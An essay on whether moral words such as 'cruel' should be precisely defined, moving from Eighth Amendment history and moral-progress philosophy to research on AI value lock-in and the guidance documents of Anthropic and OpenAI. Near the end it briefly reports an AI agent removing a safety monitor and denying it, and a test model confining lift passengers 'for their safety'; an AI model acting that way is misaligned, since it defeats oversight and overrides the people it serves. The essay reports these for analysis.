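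People complained from the start that the phrase was imprecise. According to GPO's *Eighth Amendment* (2022), part of the US Government Publishing Office's commentary on the Constitution, James Iredell wrote in 1788 that such words would have been too vague to be of any consequence. In Congress the next year, one member called them "too indefinite". Another, Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire, said that it was sometimes necessary to hang a man, and that villains often deserved whipping and perhaps having their ears cut off. He asked whether Congress was to give up these punishments "because they are cruel". Livermore seems to have thought them cruel but necessary. This seems to fit Moody-Adams's account of past failures better than the view that he had yet to learn what the word covered.

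We can make a fair guess at what a list from 1791 would have permitted, because the US Congress passed a criminal code in 1790. It prescribed death for forging government securities, as well as for treason, murder and piracy. Thieves faced up to 39 lashes in public, and perjurers an hour in the pillory. A court could send an executed murderer's body to a surgeon for dissection. Livermore's colleagues treated cutting off ears as a serious crime, at least when private citizens did it, and punished it with up to seven years in prison.

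The list would also have ruled out some things. In 1878 the Supreme Court asked roughly what the framers would have thought cruel. It said that the clause certainly forbade torture, and its examples, as given in the GPO commentary, include burning alive, disembowelling and public dissection. But the code of 1790 had provided for dissection, though not necessarily in public, so even judges who looked back to the founders had moved away from them a little.

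A list of banned punishments could not have included ones that nobody had thought of. In 1910 the Court rejected a sentence of fifteen years' hard labour in chains and perpetual surveillance for falsifying public documents in the Philippines, then an American territory. It reasoned that the framers had wanted to prevent other forms of cruelty as well as the ones they knew.

The US Supreme Court's *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) concerned a punishment even further from the founders' minds, the loss of citizenship. In 1944 a private named Albert Trop escaped from an army stockade in Casablanca. Less than a day later he was walking back in its general direction, cold, hungry and almost out of money, when an army truck stopped and he got in. A court martial convicted him of desertion and sentenced him to three years' hard labour and a dishonourable discharge. When he applied for a passport in 1952, he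 learned that he had also lost his citizenship because of the conviction, under a 1940 statute.

Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the nine justices, called stripping Trop of his citizenship for wartime desertion cruel and unusual. The penalty involved no physical harm, he reasoned, but it destroyed Trop's status in organised society and took away "the right to have rights". Warren wrote that the words of the Eighth Amendment are not precise and their scope is not static, so they must draw their meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". A fifth justice agreed with the result for a different reason, so that sentence lacked a majority. The maximum penalty for wartime desertion was death, and Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, asked whether anyone could seriously call loss of citizenship a worse fate.

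Warren set aside the question of the death penalty because Americans still widely accepted the punishment, so his standard followed public opinion. Dworkin instead wanted courts to ask whether death really is a cruel punishment, whatever most people believe. He also objected to saying that ideas of cruelty change and judges must keep up, because this suggests that judges are altering the Constitution when they are only enforcing it.

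Later judges mostly followed Warren. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then imposed it. Justice William O. Douglas quoted the 1910 ruling, which had said that the clause "is not fastened to the obsolete" and can gain meaning as public opinion becomes more humane. But many states passed new death-penalty laws, and four years later the Court upheld some of them. In other cases the justices have relied heavily on how many state legislatures prohibit a punishment. When judges apply the clause this way, it gives little protection to anyone whom most states want to punish harshly, and mainly requires the remaining states to adopt a change the others have made.

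### The originalist reply

Originalists hold that the Constitution means what it meant when it was adopted. They object that Warren's formula leaves unelected judges to decide how far decency has evolved. Robert Bork, a judge and leading originalist, argued that the formula invites judges to impose their own philosophy. A fixed list of banned punishments would leave any further bans to elected legislators.

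Dworkin answered that the amendment protects individuals against the majority, and that if legislatures decided what it forbids, the majority would be judge in its own cause. He granted that active judges bring a risk of tyranny, but thought the text required them to decide for themselves what is cruel. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* describes his view that the framers were careful with words and chose abstract ones because they wanted to state abstract principles. A later essay in The New York Review of Books adds that, for Dworkin, the law requires judges to make value judgements in a structured and disciplined way. Critics think the discipline is slight, because he lets judges read an awkward precedent so abstractly that it no longer constrains them.

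Another originalist reply is that the clause was never as open as Dworkin thought. John Stinneford, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause* (2025), argues that "unusual" originally meant "contrary to long usage", so the clause forbade punishments that were unjustly harsh compared with longstanding practice. His main evidence from England is the case of Titus Oates, whose lies about a Catholic plot had sent innocent people to their deaths. A court sentenced Oates to floggings, life imprisonment and four appearances a year in the pillory. Most members of both houses of Parliament later agreed that this was cruel and unusual, mainly because nobody had ever punished perjury so harshly. A judge who follows this reading compares a sentence with the traditional ones for similar crimes, which is a firmer standard than her own sense of decency.

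Stinneford's reading allows more change than a fixed list of punishments would. A punishment can become unusual after long disuse, as death for counterfeiting arguably has, and a new one can become traditional, as prison did. In 2019 the Court signalled that it would rely on the historical meaning of the clause, though it did not fully explain what it took that meaning to be. The weakness of Stinneford's reading is that judges can condemn an old cruelty only after people have largely given it up. They could not condemn whipping thieves, for example, if every state still did it.

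### Open-ended normativity

Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) makes a case for leaving room for change that does not depend on any view about judges. They base it on what they call open-ended normativity, the human capacity to reflect critically on our norms and to detect and correct errors in them. They infer that every account of moral progress, including their own, should be provisional. People have often been wrong about morality, and psychologists have found many biases that still affect us. Measuring progress by how well people follow today's norms would probably build today's errors into the measure. Buchanan and Powell think this holds even if there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, because we have little reason to believe we have found them all. People have also committed many crimes in the name of progress, and Buchanan and Powell hope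 humility would make such crimes less likely.

This is a good reason to expect any definition of a moral word to be wrong somewhere, but it isn't a reason to prefer loose words, since an exact definition can be provisional too. Buchanan and Powell warn that calling a theory "provisional" does not make up for doubtful assumptions. They put more faith in conditions that help people notice mistakes, such as good information, less inequality, and a hearing for people who have been excluded from debate.

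Their most chilling example is a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that an affectionate French grandmother wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. After a tax protest in the village attached to the family estate, the authorities had broken the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She thought the punishments set a fine example for people who might throw stones into a governor's garden. She surely had a word for cruelty, but having it did not help her neighbours, because she could not see them as people who suffered.

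Buchanan and Powell also suspect that a better understanding of a moral concept is progress only in knowledge until it improves how people act or what motivates them. In *What Is Moral Progress?*, an earlier part of the book, they count a change as moral progress in the fullest sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or results from people using them. On this view, reinterpreting a word is at most one step in the process that the first premise describes.

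### New concepts and better application

The philosophers Jinglin Zhou and Yu Yang think that Moody-Adams describes only one of three ways in which better concepts bring about moral progress. People can deepen a concept they have, create a new one, or get better at applying one that stays the same. Zhou and Yang treat a concept as a kind of theory about what belongs in a category and why. Someone who comes to believe that animals can be victims of injustice has changed her theory of justice. If she already believed this and learns from a documentary how animals live on factory farms, she keeps the same theory but discovers that factory farming is unjust under it.

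"Sexual harassment" and "marital rape" are examples of new concepts. From 1969, American women met in consciousness-raising groups and compared experiences that many had blamed on their own failings. They noticed what these experiences had in common, including who usually caused them, and gave them names. Gloria Steinem later remarked that people used to call such things just "life". In surveys of federal employees between 1980 and 1994, about 40% of the women reported sexual harassment.

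In these cases moral progress came through a more specific word. "Unjust" was open in meaning and had been available throughout, but it had not helped women see what they had in common. Moody-Adams could reply that a concept like sexual harassment only deepens an older one, such as unjust domination. Zhou and Yang answer that nobody could infer from a general theory of domination how a particular form of it works or who its usual victims are. Often people form the specific concept first, and it then gives them a reason to revise the general one.

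American law on sexual harassment needed both a general word, "discriminate", and a specific term, "sexual harassment". The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate because of sex, but did not mention harassment, and in the mid-1970s several judges treated a supervisor's advances as his private affair. Women used the specific term to identify the wrong. Once lawyers could name and describe the pattern, courts began to accept that it was a form of discrimination, which the Act already prohibited, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1986.

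"Marital rape" gives more support to the argument from progress. Many American states defined rape as something a man did to a woman who was not his wife. This definition was exact about marriage, and it made "marital rape" a contradiction in terms. The phrase made sense only because people could use "rape" more broadly than the law did. Marital rape remained legal in parts of the United States until 1993. In England, judges abolished the husband's exemption in 1991 without waiting for Parliament. But they did so while upholding the conviction of a man who could have cited centuries of legal authority that a husband could not commit this crime. He did not get the fair warning that exact laws are supposed to give.

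Progress of the third kind does not require a word to mean more than its definition. Zhou and Yang compare it to a botany student slowly learning to spot wild carrot in the field, when she already knows from her textbook that the plant has a single tiny purple flower among its white ones. They also describe villagers in the Second World War who talked of throwing a small Jewish girl, Renée Lindenberg, into a well. A woman who overheard them said that the girl was not a dog after all, and they let her live. The villagers already knew what a human being was, but they needed to see that the girl was one.

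The #MeToo hashtag had a similar effect on a far larger scale in 2017, when about 4.7 million people took part on Facebook in less than a day. Many readers learned how common harassment was without changing their view of what counts as harassment. Others did change their view, for example when men's accounts persuaded them that victims need not be women. An exact definition can help people apply a concept they already have.

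### Liberty and torture

Vague words can also help people to do wrong with a clear conscience. Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 stated that all men are by nature equally free, yet George Mason, who wrote most of it, owned slaves. Some delegates saw the difficulty and added a phrase about men who "enter into a state of society", which they took to exclude slaves. It would have been uglier but more honest to state exactly whose liberty they meant.

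Massachusetts put similar words in its constitution, and in 1783 its chief justice told a jury that they were incompatible with slavery. The same kind of phrase therefore helped to end slavery in one state but coexisted with it in another for almost ninety years. Ending it took a civil war and the Thirteenth Amendment (1865), which forbids slavery by name but makes an exception for the punishment of crime. Southern states used that exception to force prisoners to work. Exact wording could also protect slavery. The Confederate constitution of 1861 prohibited any law impairing "the right of property in negro slaves", which was too explicit for any judge to reinterpret as a promise of freedom.

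Words that are open to reinterpretation can also change for the worse. Americans wanted a bill of rights partly because they feared that Congress would adopt the torture practised in continental Europe, a fear Patrick Henry voiced in Virginia. In a 2002 memo, US Justice Department lawyers interpreted a statute that defined torture as the infliction of severe pain or suffering. They decided that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, which gave interrogators wide latitude. The government withdrew the memo two years later. The Army left less to interpret in 2006 by listing banned methods, including waterboarding, and in 2015 Congress extended the Army's interrogation rules to other agencies.

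Warren assumed that society was maturing. If public opinion becomes crueller, judges who follow it will allow crueller punishments. Comparing punishments with long usage, as Stinneford does, guards against this better, but it also protects cruel punishments that are already traditional.

### Definitions that people can revise

The argument from progress, as it stands, fails at its third premise. People who adopt an exact definition for some purpose can still use the word more broadly elsewhere, and they can replace the definition when they find a fault in it. An ordinary statute authorized the lashes and the pillory, and Congress abolished both in 1839 by passing another, without any judge having to reinterpret "cruel". If the Constitution had contained a list permitting them, two thirds of each house and three quarters of the states would have had to agree to change it. How much an exact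 definition hinders progress depends largely on how hard it is to amend.

But people could argue for changing the statute only because they could still call a lawful punishment cruel. If "cruel" had meant no more than "not on the official list", that complaint would have made no sense. The second premise is true, since reformers do need some word that means more than the official definition. But the law doesn't have to use that word, and the word doesn't have to have borderline cases. Campaigners against marital rape had such a word in ordinary English while the statutes remained exact.

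A weaker argument survives:

1. People are probably wrong about some of what their moral words cover.
2. They can correct these errors only if they can criticise the definitions they use and replace them.
3. So they should not put any definition of a moral word beyond criticism or replacement.

This is a reason to keep moral words revisable, but not a reason to value vagueness as such. It also counts against some very loose words, such as "disloyal" when a government alone decides who is disloyal, because citizens cannot correct how officials use the word.

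The argument does not settle how easy it should be to revise a definition. If a definition is too easy to change, people cannot rely on it, and someone who wants to torture prisoners can get it changed. Anyone who makes a ban on torture hard to amend is betting that later generations are more likely than she is to be wrong about torture. That is probably a good bet, but the people who wrote the Confederate constitution were also confident when they protected slavery in it, and they were wrong.

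## Whether fixed definitions in AI would freeze moral change

However hard a constitution is to amend, it doesn't control how people talk, so campaigners can go on using "cruel" more broadly than the courts do. A definition inside a widely used AI system might affect ordinary speech as well. Some researchers fear that this would lead to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to revise. It could happen in five steps:

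1. Developers train a system to apply a certain definition of a moral word, which then stays the same.
2. The system applies it in a vast number of conversations and decisions.
3. Text that the system writes enters the training data of later systems, which learn the same definition.
4. People treat the system as an authority and adopt its use of the word.
5. Other uses of the word become rare, so people have less to criticise the definition with.

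### Evidence for the steps

The first two steps need little argument. A model's trained parameters normally stay the same while people use it, and popular models answer enormous numbers of questions. But developers can change a model's instructions at any time and regularly replace the model itself, so a definition lasts only if each new model keeps it.

Later AI systems will encounter text that earlier ones wrote. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, so a developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less of this text. These figures don't show whether the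 text uses moral words differently from text that people write.

There is also evidence that people respect AI's moral advice. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated this advice as comparable to that of professional ethicists, or better. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found that people also adopt it. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots, which reasoned from either universal moral rules or overall well-being, and judged it again. Each group moved towards its chatbot's theory. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and 0.98 in their inclination to maximise well-being. Two weeks later the differences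 were still 0.53 and 0.73. Some people may simply have remembered the chatbot's arguments about those dilemmas, but in a second experiment the shift also affected how people evaluated social policies.

Ordinary assistants don't usually argue for one moral theory, and their influence seems to be weaker. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The conversations increased the weight people gave to personal goals by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the effect had almost gone by the next dilemma. People's values did not become detectably more alike. The paper also describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five minutes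 with a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A system that applies a definition of "cruel" without saying so falls somewhere between a neutral chatbot and one that tries to change people's judgements.

The last step has the least support. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analysed 1.4 million podcast episodes and found that ChatGPT had measurably influenced unscripted talk, making words it uses unusually often, such as "delve", more common. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in speech, but could not rule out that they were already spreading. Even if AI did cause the rise, people can adopt "delve" without losing the word "dig". Nobody has shown that a broader use of a word like "cruel" disappears because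 AI systems use a narrower one.

### The loop between models and users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to study the steps together. It starts with a mathematical model in which one assistant serves *N* − 1 users, who do not talk to each other. Everyone is trying to estimate some quantity from imperfect observations. The assistant combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user takes as independent evidence. But the report already includes what that user told the assistant, so she counts her own opinion twice. The assistant then learns her strengthened opinion and passes it on to everyone else.

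Let *a* be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the assistant's. If

(*N* − 1)*ab* > 1,

the group becomes ever more confident in a false answer. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. This condition sounds easier to meet than it is, since, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows.

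They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model were given opinions from a Reddit forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But language models may be more easily influenced than people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play the parts of 341 real participants in an earlier study, and 11 of the models followed other people's opinions more closely than the participants had. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), however, five of six models showed no systematic bias in either direction when given each person's actual starting view. The Reddit opinions partly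 meet that condition, so excessive conformity is the more serious doubt about the simulation.

Qiu and colleagues examined about 838,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. The study also measured only the range of ideas people mention, and users could mention fewer ideas while disagreeing just as much about what is cruel. A year later, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026)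 still said that no one had studied the complete loop, in which AI systems make people's output more uniform and are then trained on that output.

### A model of changing norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, ask what would happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant while social conditions kept changing. The Google DeepMind paper uses equations and simulations, with no data from real people. Each of 1,000 simulated people has values *V*, represented as a point in a 60-dimensional space. The person's assistant has an estimate *M* of those values. A third point, *E*, represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it may drift slowly or jump.

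At each step, a person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *E* by learning from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards *M* under the assistant's influence. She also moves towards her neighbours' average and explores a little at random. The assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards *V*. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate of her. They vary these rates, the network that connects people, and how fast and how suddenly *E* changes.

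If *E* drifts at a constant speed, people eventually trail behind it by

(1 + α/λ)/*w* steps.

With their default learning rate, *w* = 0.05, this gives:

| Assistant's influence, α | Assistant's learning rate, λ | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

An assistant with the default settings doubles the delay because it keeps pulling people towards their old values. An assistant that learns faster adds less delay. After a sudden jump in *E*, simulated people with weak assistants recovered quickly, while those with strong ones stayed far behind. The people with strong assistants also kept using them, because use in the model depends on whether the assistant agrees with the user, and the two can agree even when both are out of date.

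Institutions can make the delay worse. Suppose *E* depends partly on laws and customs that respond to public opinion as fast as people learn. Change is then half as fast as outside events alone would make it, a third as fast with default assistants, and a sixth as fast with α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

But they also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. In the basic model, assistants therefore delay moral change without stopping it. This is because each assistant learns from its user, unlike a fixed definition.

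An extension in the appendix is closer to the case of a definition. Here the assistant also moves towards a fixed point *C*, the developer's values, at a rate *k*. Leaving out the neighbours, people finally settle at

(*wE* + *cC*)/(*w* + *c*), where *c* = α*k*/(λ + *k*).

If α, λ and *k* are all 0.1, then *c* equals *w* and people stop permanently halfway between the developer's values and the ones that would serve them best. The same pull makes communities more alike. Two groups best served by values of +1 and −1 end up at +0.5 and −0.5 if the developer's value is 0, and at +0.25 and −0.25 if neighbours also influence each other at the default rate. In this model, then, a fixed definition causes the feared lock-in as long as it keeps a constant pull on people.

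Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence and learn faster when its user falls behind changing conditions. Reducing influence alone can fail, because an assistant with an outdated picture of the user will later pull her back towards it. Each step requires the assistant to know how far she is from *E*. No real assistant can observe that distance, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it would have to rely on stand-ins.

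They take the familiar view that guidance favouring judgement over rules should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances. This is plausible, but their model doesn't test it, since it doesn't include any reasoning. A system whose judgements stayed as they were when training ended would be just another fixed point *C*.

### Undefined words have a date

A model has to interpret the word "cruel" to apply it. If the word is left undefined, the model will use the interpretation it learned from its training data, which stop at a certain date, so leaving the word undefined would not keep its meaning open.

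A model can retain the moral usage of its training text without being given fixed definitions, as models trained only on old text illustrate. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on text from before 1913 and taught to answer in the vocabulary of historical documents. Neither could have learned the word "genocide", which the lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined in the 1940s. Even without a definition of "rape", a model trained on text up to 1930 would probably exclude husbands who force their wives to have sex, as American law did then. Today's models are trained on newer text, but we can't yet tell which of their readings of moral words will later look as bad.

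A meaning that a model learns from text is still less rigid than a fixed definition. John Stuart Mill condemned a husband's legal power over his wife's body in 1869, so old text contains some of the dissent as well as the law. A user who asks the model for the case against the law might get it, but the user has to know what to ask for, and most people will see only the model's default answer. If developers trained a model to treat one definition as the only acceptable answer, that dissent would be harder to reach.

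A written definition at least lets people see what it leaves out. If a hospital's AI assistant has a definition of "harm" that omits humiliation, patients can quote the definition and demand a change. If "harm" is undefined, the next version of the assistant may treat humiliation differently without anyone having decided that it should.

Writing a definition down does not entirely prevent a model from interpreting it in a dated way. If cruelty is defined as "causing needless suffering", the model still has to fill in whose suffering counts and what makes it needless. The right to complain about a definition also does not give anyone the power to amend it. If only the developer can amend it, patients may see exactly what is wrong with the definition but be unable to change it.

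### When change is for the worse

Moral change isn't always progress, and people may have good reasons to keep their existing values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values may sometimes protect people. Their result that more influence always makes people worse off depends on assuming that *E* is the right destination.

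If *E* instead stands for whatever brings approval in a frightened country that has begun to accept torture, the equations are the same, but a fixed definition of "torture" now stops people halfway towards accepting it. An assistant that relaxed its influence whenever its users fell behind *E* would let them continue towards accepting torture just when the definition was doing some good. This is a serious objection to making systems as adaptable as possible.

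Assistants may also cause drift. Without being told to, the chatbots in the study by Rahman and colleagues briefly made people care more about personal goals. A company or government that deliberately gave a chatbot a moral theory could produce the longer-lasting shifts that Lyu and colleagues found.

One response to harmful drift is to make a definition easy to extend and hard to narrow. Developers could add new methods to a list of tortures at any time, but could remove one only after a long public process. This works well for "torture", because nobody has a good claim to be allowed to torture. It works less well for "harm", since each extension may restrict what somebody else can do or say, and the people restricted may have good reason to object.

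### Three remedies

Developers could try to avoid freezing moral change by revising their definitions on a schedule, having systems follow current human usage, or letting systems reason about what a moral word should mean.

Scheduled revision can work even if the revisers have no special insight. Suppose people have settled halfway between an outdated definition and the values that would serve them best. If the revisers move the definition to where people now are, people will settle halfway across the remaining gap. After three such revisions, the definition will have covered seven eighths of the original distance. But this relies on people learning from their own experience. If they learn at a fifth of that rate, three revisions cover only about 42% of the distance.

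Revision can fail because a committee has no time to reopen the old text and simply renews it. It can also be captured by people who want a weaker definition if they take part without the people the definition protects. Revising a definition also doesn't change copies of a model that others have already downloaded. Still, outsiders can see when a committee misses a revision date or adopts a bad amendment.

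**Deference to current usage** avoids the wait, but that usage may not be independent of the system's own influence. If people pick up their assistants' use of "cruel", a survey of usage will seem to confirm the assistants' definition. Developers could use only text from before AI became common, but that would fix the word's meaning at an even earlier date. Even if usage were fully independent, a system that deferred to it would repeat the majority's errors, including accepting torture if a frightened country came to accept it.

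Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *ProgressGym* that following usage also tends to reinforce the status quo. They trained 18 models on text from nine centuries, two for each, to stand in for people of the time. They then compared retraining an AI system on each century's values with extrapolating the trend into later centuries. Neither approach was consistently better at anticipating later values. Retraining scored slightly higher with one training method (31.7 against 30.1), while extrapolation scored higher with another (29.5 against 23.3). They call these results exploratory, and their historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent.

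The scoring has a deeper problem, which is that it counts closeness to later values as progress even if those values are worse. In the decades before the American Civil War, Southern defenders of slavery went from calling it a necessary evil to calling it a positive good. A system that extrapolated from white Southern opinion in 1850 would have moved further towards the view that slavery was just.

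**Letting the system reason** is the only one of the three that could find an error nearly everyone shares. Its reasoning might show that people's reasons for condemning cruelty to dogs apply equally to pigs, even if current usage implies otherwise. But the reasons a system gives may not be what produces its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that all of them, unlike people, mostly gave justifications from the two highest stages of a scale of moral development. Some combined these justifications with choices typical of lower stages.

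An AI system that reasons well poses another risk. If everyone hears the same argument from one persuasive system, people may stop working out for themselves what "cruel" covers. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that their views can change considerably. If the argument contains a mistake, most of the people who might have caught it will already have heard the same system argue for it.

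Scheduled revision seems safer to rely on than surveys of usage or arguments from AI systems, because its failures are the easiest to notice. The surveys and arguments can still inform the revisers, who should also hear from people who rarely use AI systems. A system that thinks its definition of "cruel" wrongly excludes pigs could propose an amendment, while continuing to apply the published text until people had accepted or rejected the change.

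## Undefined moral words in the documents that guide AI

Some AI developers publish the documents that guide their models' behavior, so anyone can check which moral words those documents define. Anthropic's is called a constitution, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

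### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It accepts that judgment makes the company's model, Claude, less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it says that rules make most sense where errors would have very serious consequences, where the model's own judgment may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

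This third reason goes against the common view that people mainly exploit exact rules. A user who knows that Claude weighs reasons can invent some. He can say that he is a doctor, or that a child will die unless Claude answers. Claude can't check his story, and if it fails he can try another. Invented reasons are much less likely to get him past a flat prohibition.

The document therefore lists seven "hard constraints" that Claude must keep whatever anyone tells it. They forbid, for example, helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. These constraints are strict but not exact, since people have argued for centuries about what makes power illegitimate. So Anthropic applies them only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, and leaves doubtful cases to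 judgment. An absolute ban can use a vague word if it covers only the word's clear cases.

The constitution does not define "good" or "ethical". It says that such words have their ordinary meaning, whatever that turns out to be. It leaves open whether ordinary moral talk refers to objective truths, reflects a human consensus or is partly confused. It uses "good values" to mean real care about doing right, together with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed list of correct values.

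The father in Dworkin's example did much the same when he told his children to be fair without giving them a theory of fairness. Leaving moral words undefined also spares the company from taking sides on what "wrong" refers to, which philosophers are far from settling. But in practice Claude gets the normal meaning from its training text, which only records usage up to a certain date.

The document gives more detail about "harm." Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the same help is freely available elsewhere. But the document doesn't specify how to weigh these factors. Trieweiler criticized Montana's speeding law for the same omission. His complaint has less force here because Claude doesn't face prison for guessing wrong, though users do lose some ability to predict what it will refuse.

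Anthropic also has a reason to avoid narrow rules, one that no legislature shares. Suppose developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user mentions an emotional problem, even when this would do the user no good. The constitution warns that Claude might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is plausible, since training on a narrow task has sometimes changed a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. But it is a reason to avoid only rules that serve users badly, since a rule that nearly always served them well would not teach that lesson.

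### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The current version of its Model Spec, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This explains what the model should do about harm but not which consequences are harmful.

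The Spec settles many questions by specifying whose instruction counts. OpenAI's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. Most hard rules are prohibitions. A hard rule applies if a user asks for help with a bomb, but if he asks the model to insult him for fun, his request normally overrides the default against abuse. Some defaults are firmer than others. A user can change the model's tone just by the way he writes, but he has to ask explicitly for it to depart from objectivity. The model can often apply this scheme without deciding what is good for anyone.

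OpenAI also tries to limit how its models use its vaguest aim. Its *Model Spec* (2025) opened with the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but the March essay says that OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue this goal on their own. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. The opening statement of aims serves only to resolve doubts about how to apply the rest of the document.

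The essay also argues that even a very capable model would need more than "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about values and so intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make. With so short an instruction, the public would have nothing specific to dispute, and the model would decide for itself what to refuse. The essay adds that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models act more independently.

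OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus once they wrote down a trade-off precisely enough to see what they disagreed about. This is some evidence against the view that people agree on moral words only while the words stay vague. However, it comes from colleagues at one company who had to agree on something before they could publish.

Both companies specify the meaning of "honest" more precisely than that of "good". Many people think an honest person can tell a white lie about an unwanted present, but both companies' documents include an instruction not to tell white lies. That one sentence settles a large class of doubtful cases with few drawbacks, and nobody has found a sentence that does the same for "good".

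In October, OpenAI moved some way towards relying on judgment. The new Spec drops most of its detailed style rules, and the announcement says that models need to understand human values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against both following instructions only literally, which fails people in cases they did not foresee, and privately deciding what they "really" want, which takes the choice away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as his decision.

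Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the two companies' documents have become less alike, because OpenAI's consists of rules of action while Anthropic's emphasizes character. He regrets that the new Spec dropped its sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not consider matters of style.

Better wording can do only so much in either case. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the update, Constantin reports, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which was a clear case of dishonesty.

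### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

When a document leaves "harm" undefined, different readers may apply it differently, and so may the same reader on different occasions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, ran a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there now risked more harm.

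Such shifts also matter for training. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a principle picked at random. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and developers train on those judgments. If the judging model sometimes counts a damaged reputation as harm and sometimes doesn't, the training signal will be inconsistent.

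He and colleagues measure disagreement with entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. A panel of interpreters decides whether a conversation complies with a rule. If a share *p*(*y*) of them gives verdict *y*, disagreement about that conversation is

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

For a yes-or-no verdict, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. With twelve interpreters, *D* is 0.41 if one dissents and 0.65 if two do.

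The rules came from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, which was mostly a list of one-sentence principles. The researchers turned 56 of these into statements of the form "Your response must ...". For testing, they drew 5,000 English conversations of moderate length from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and chatbots.

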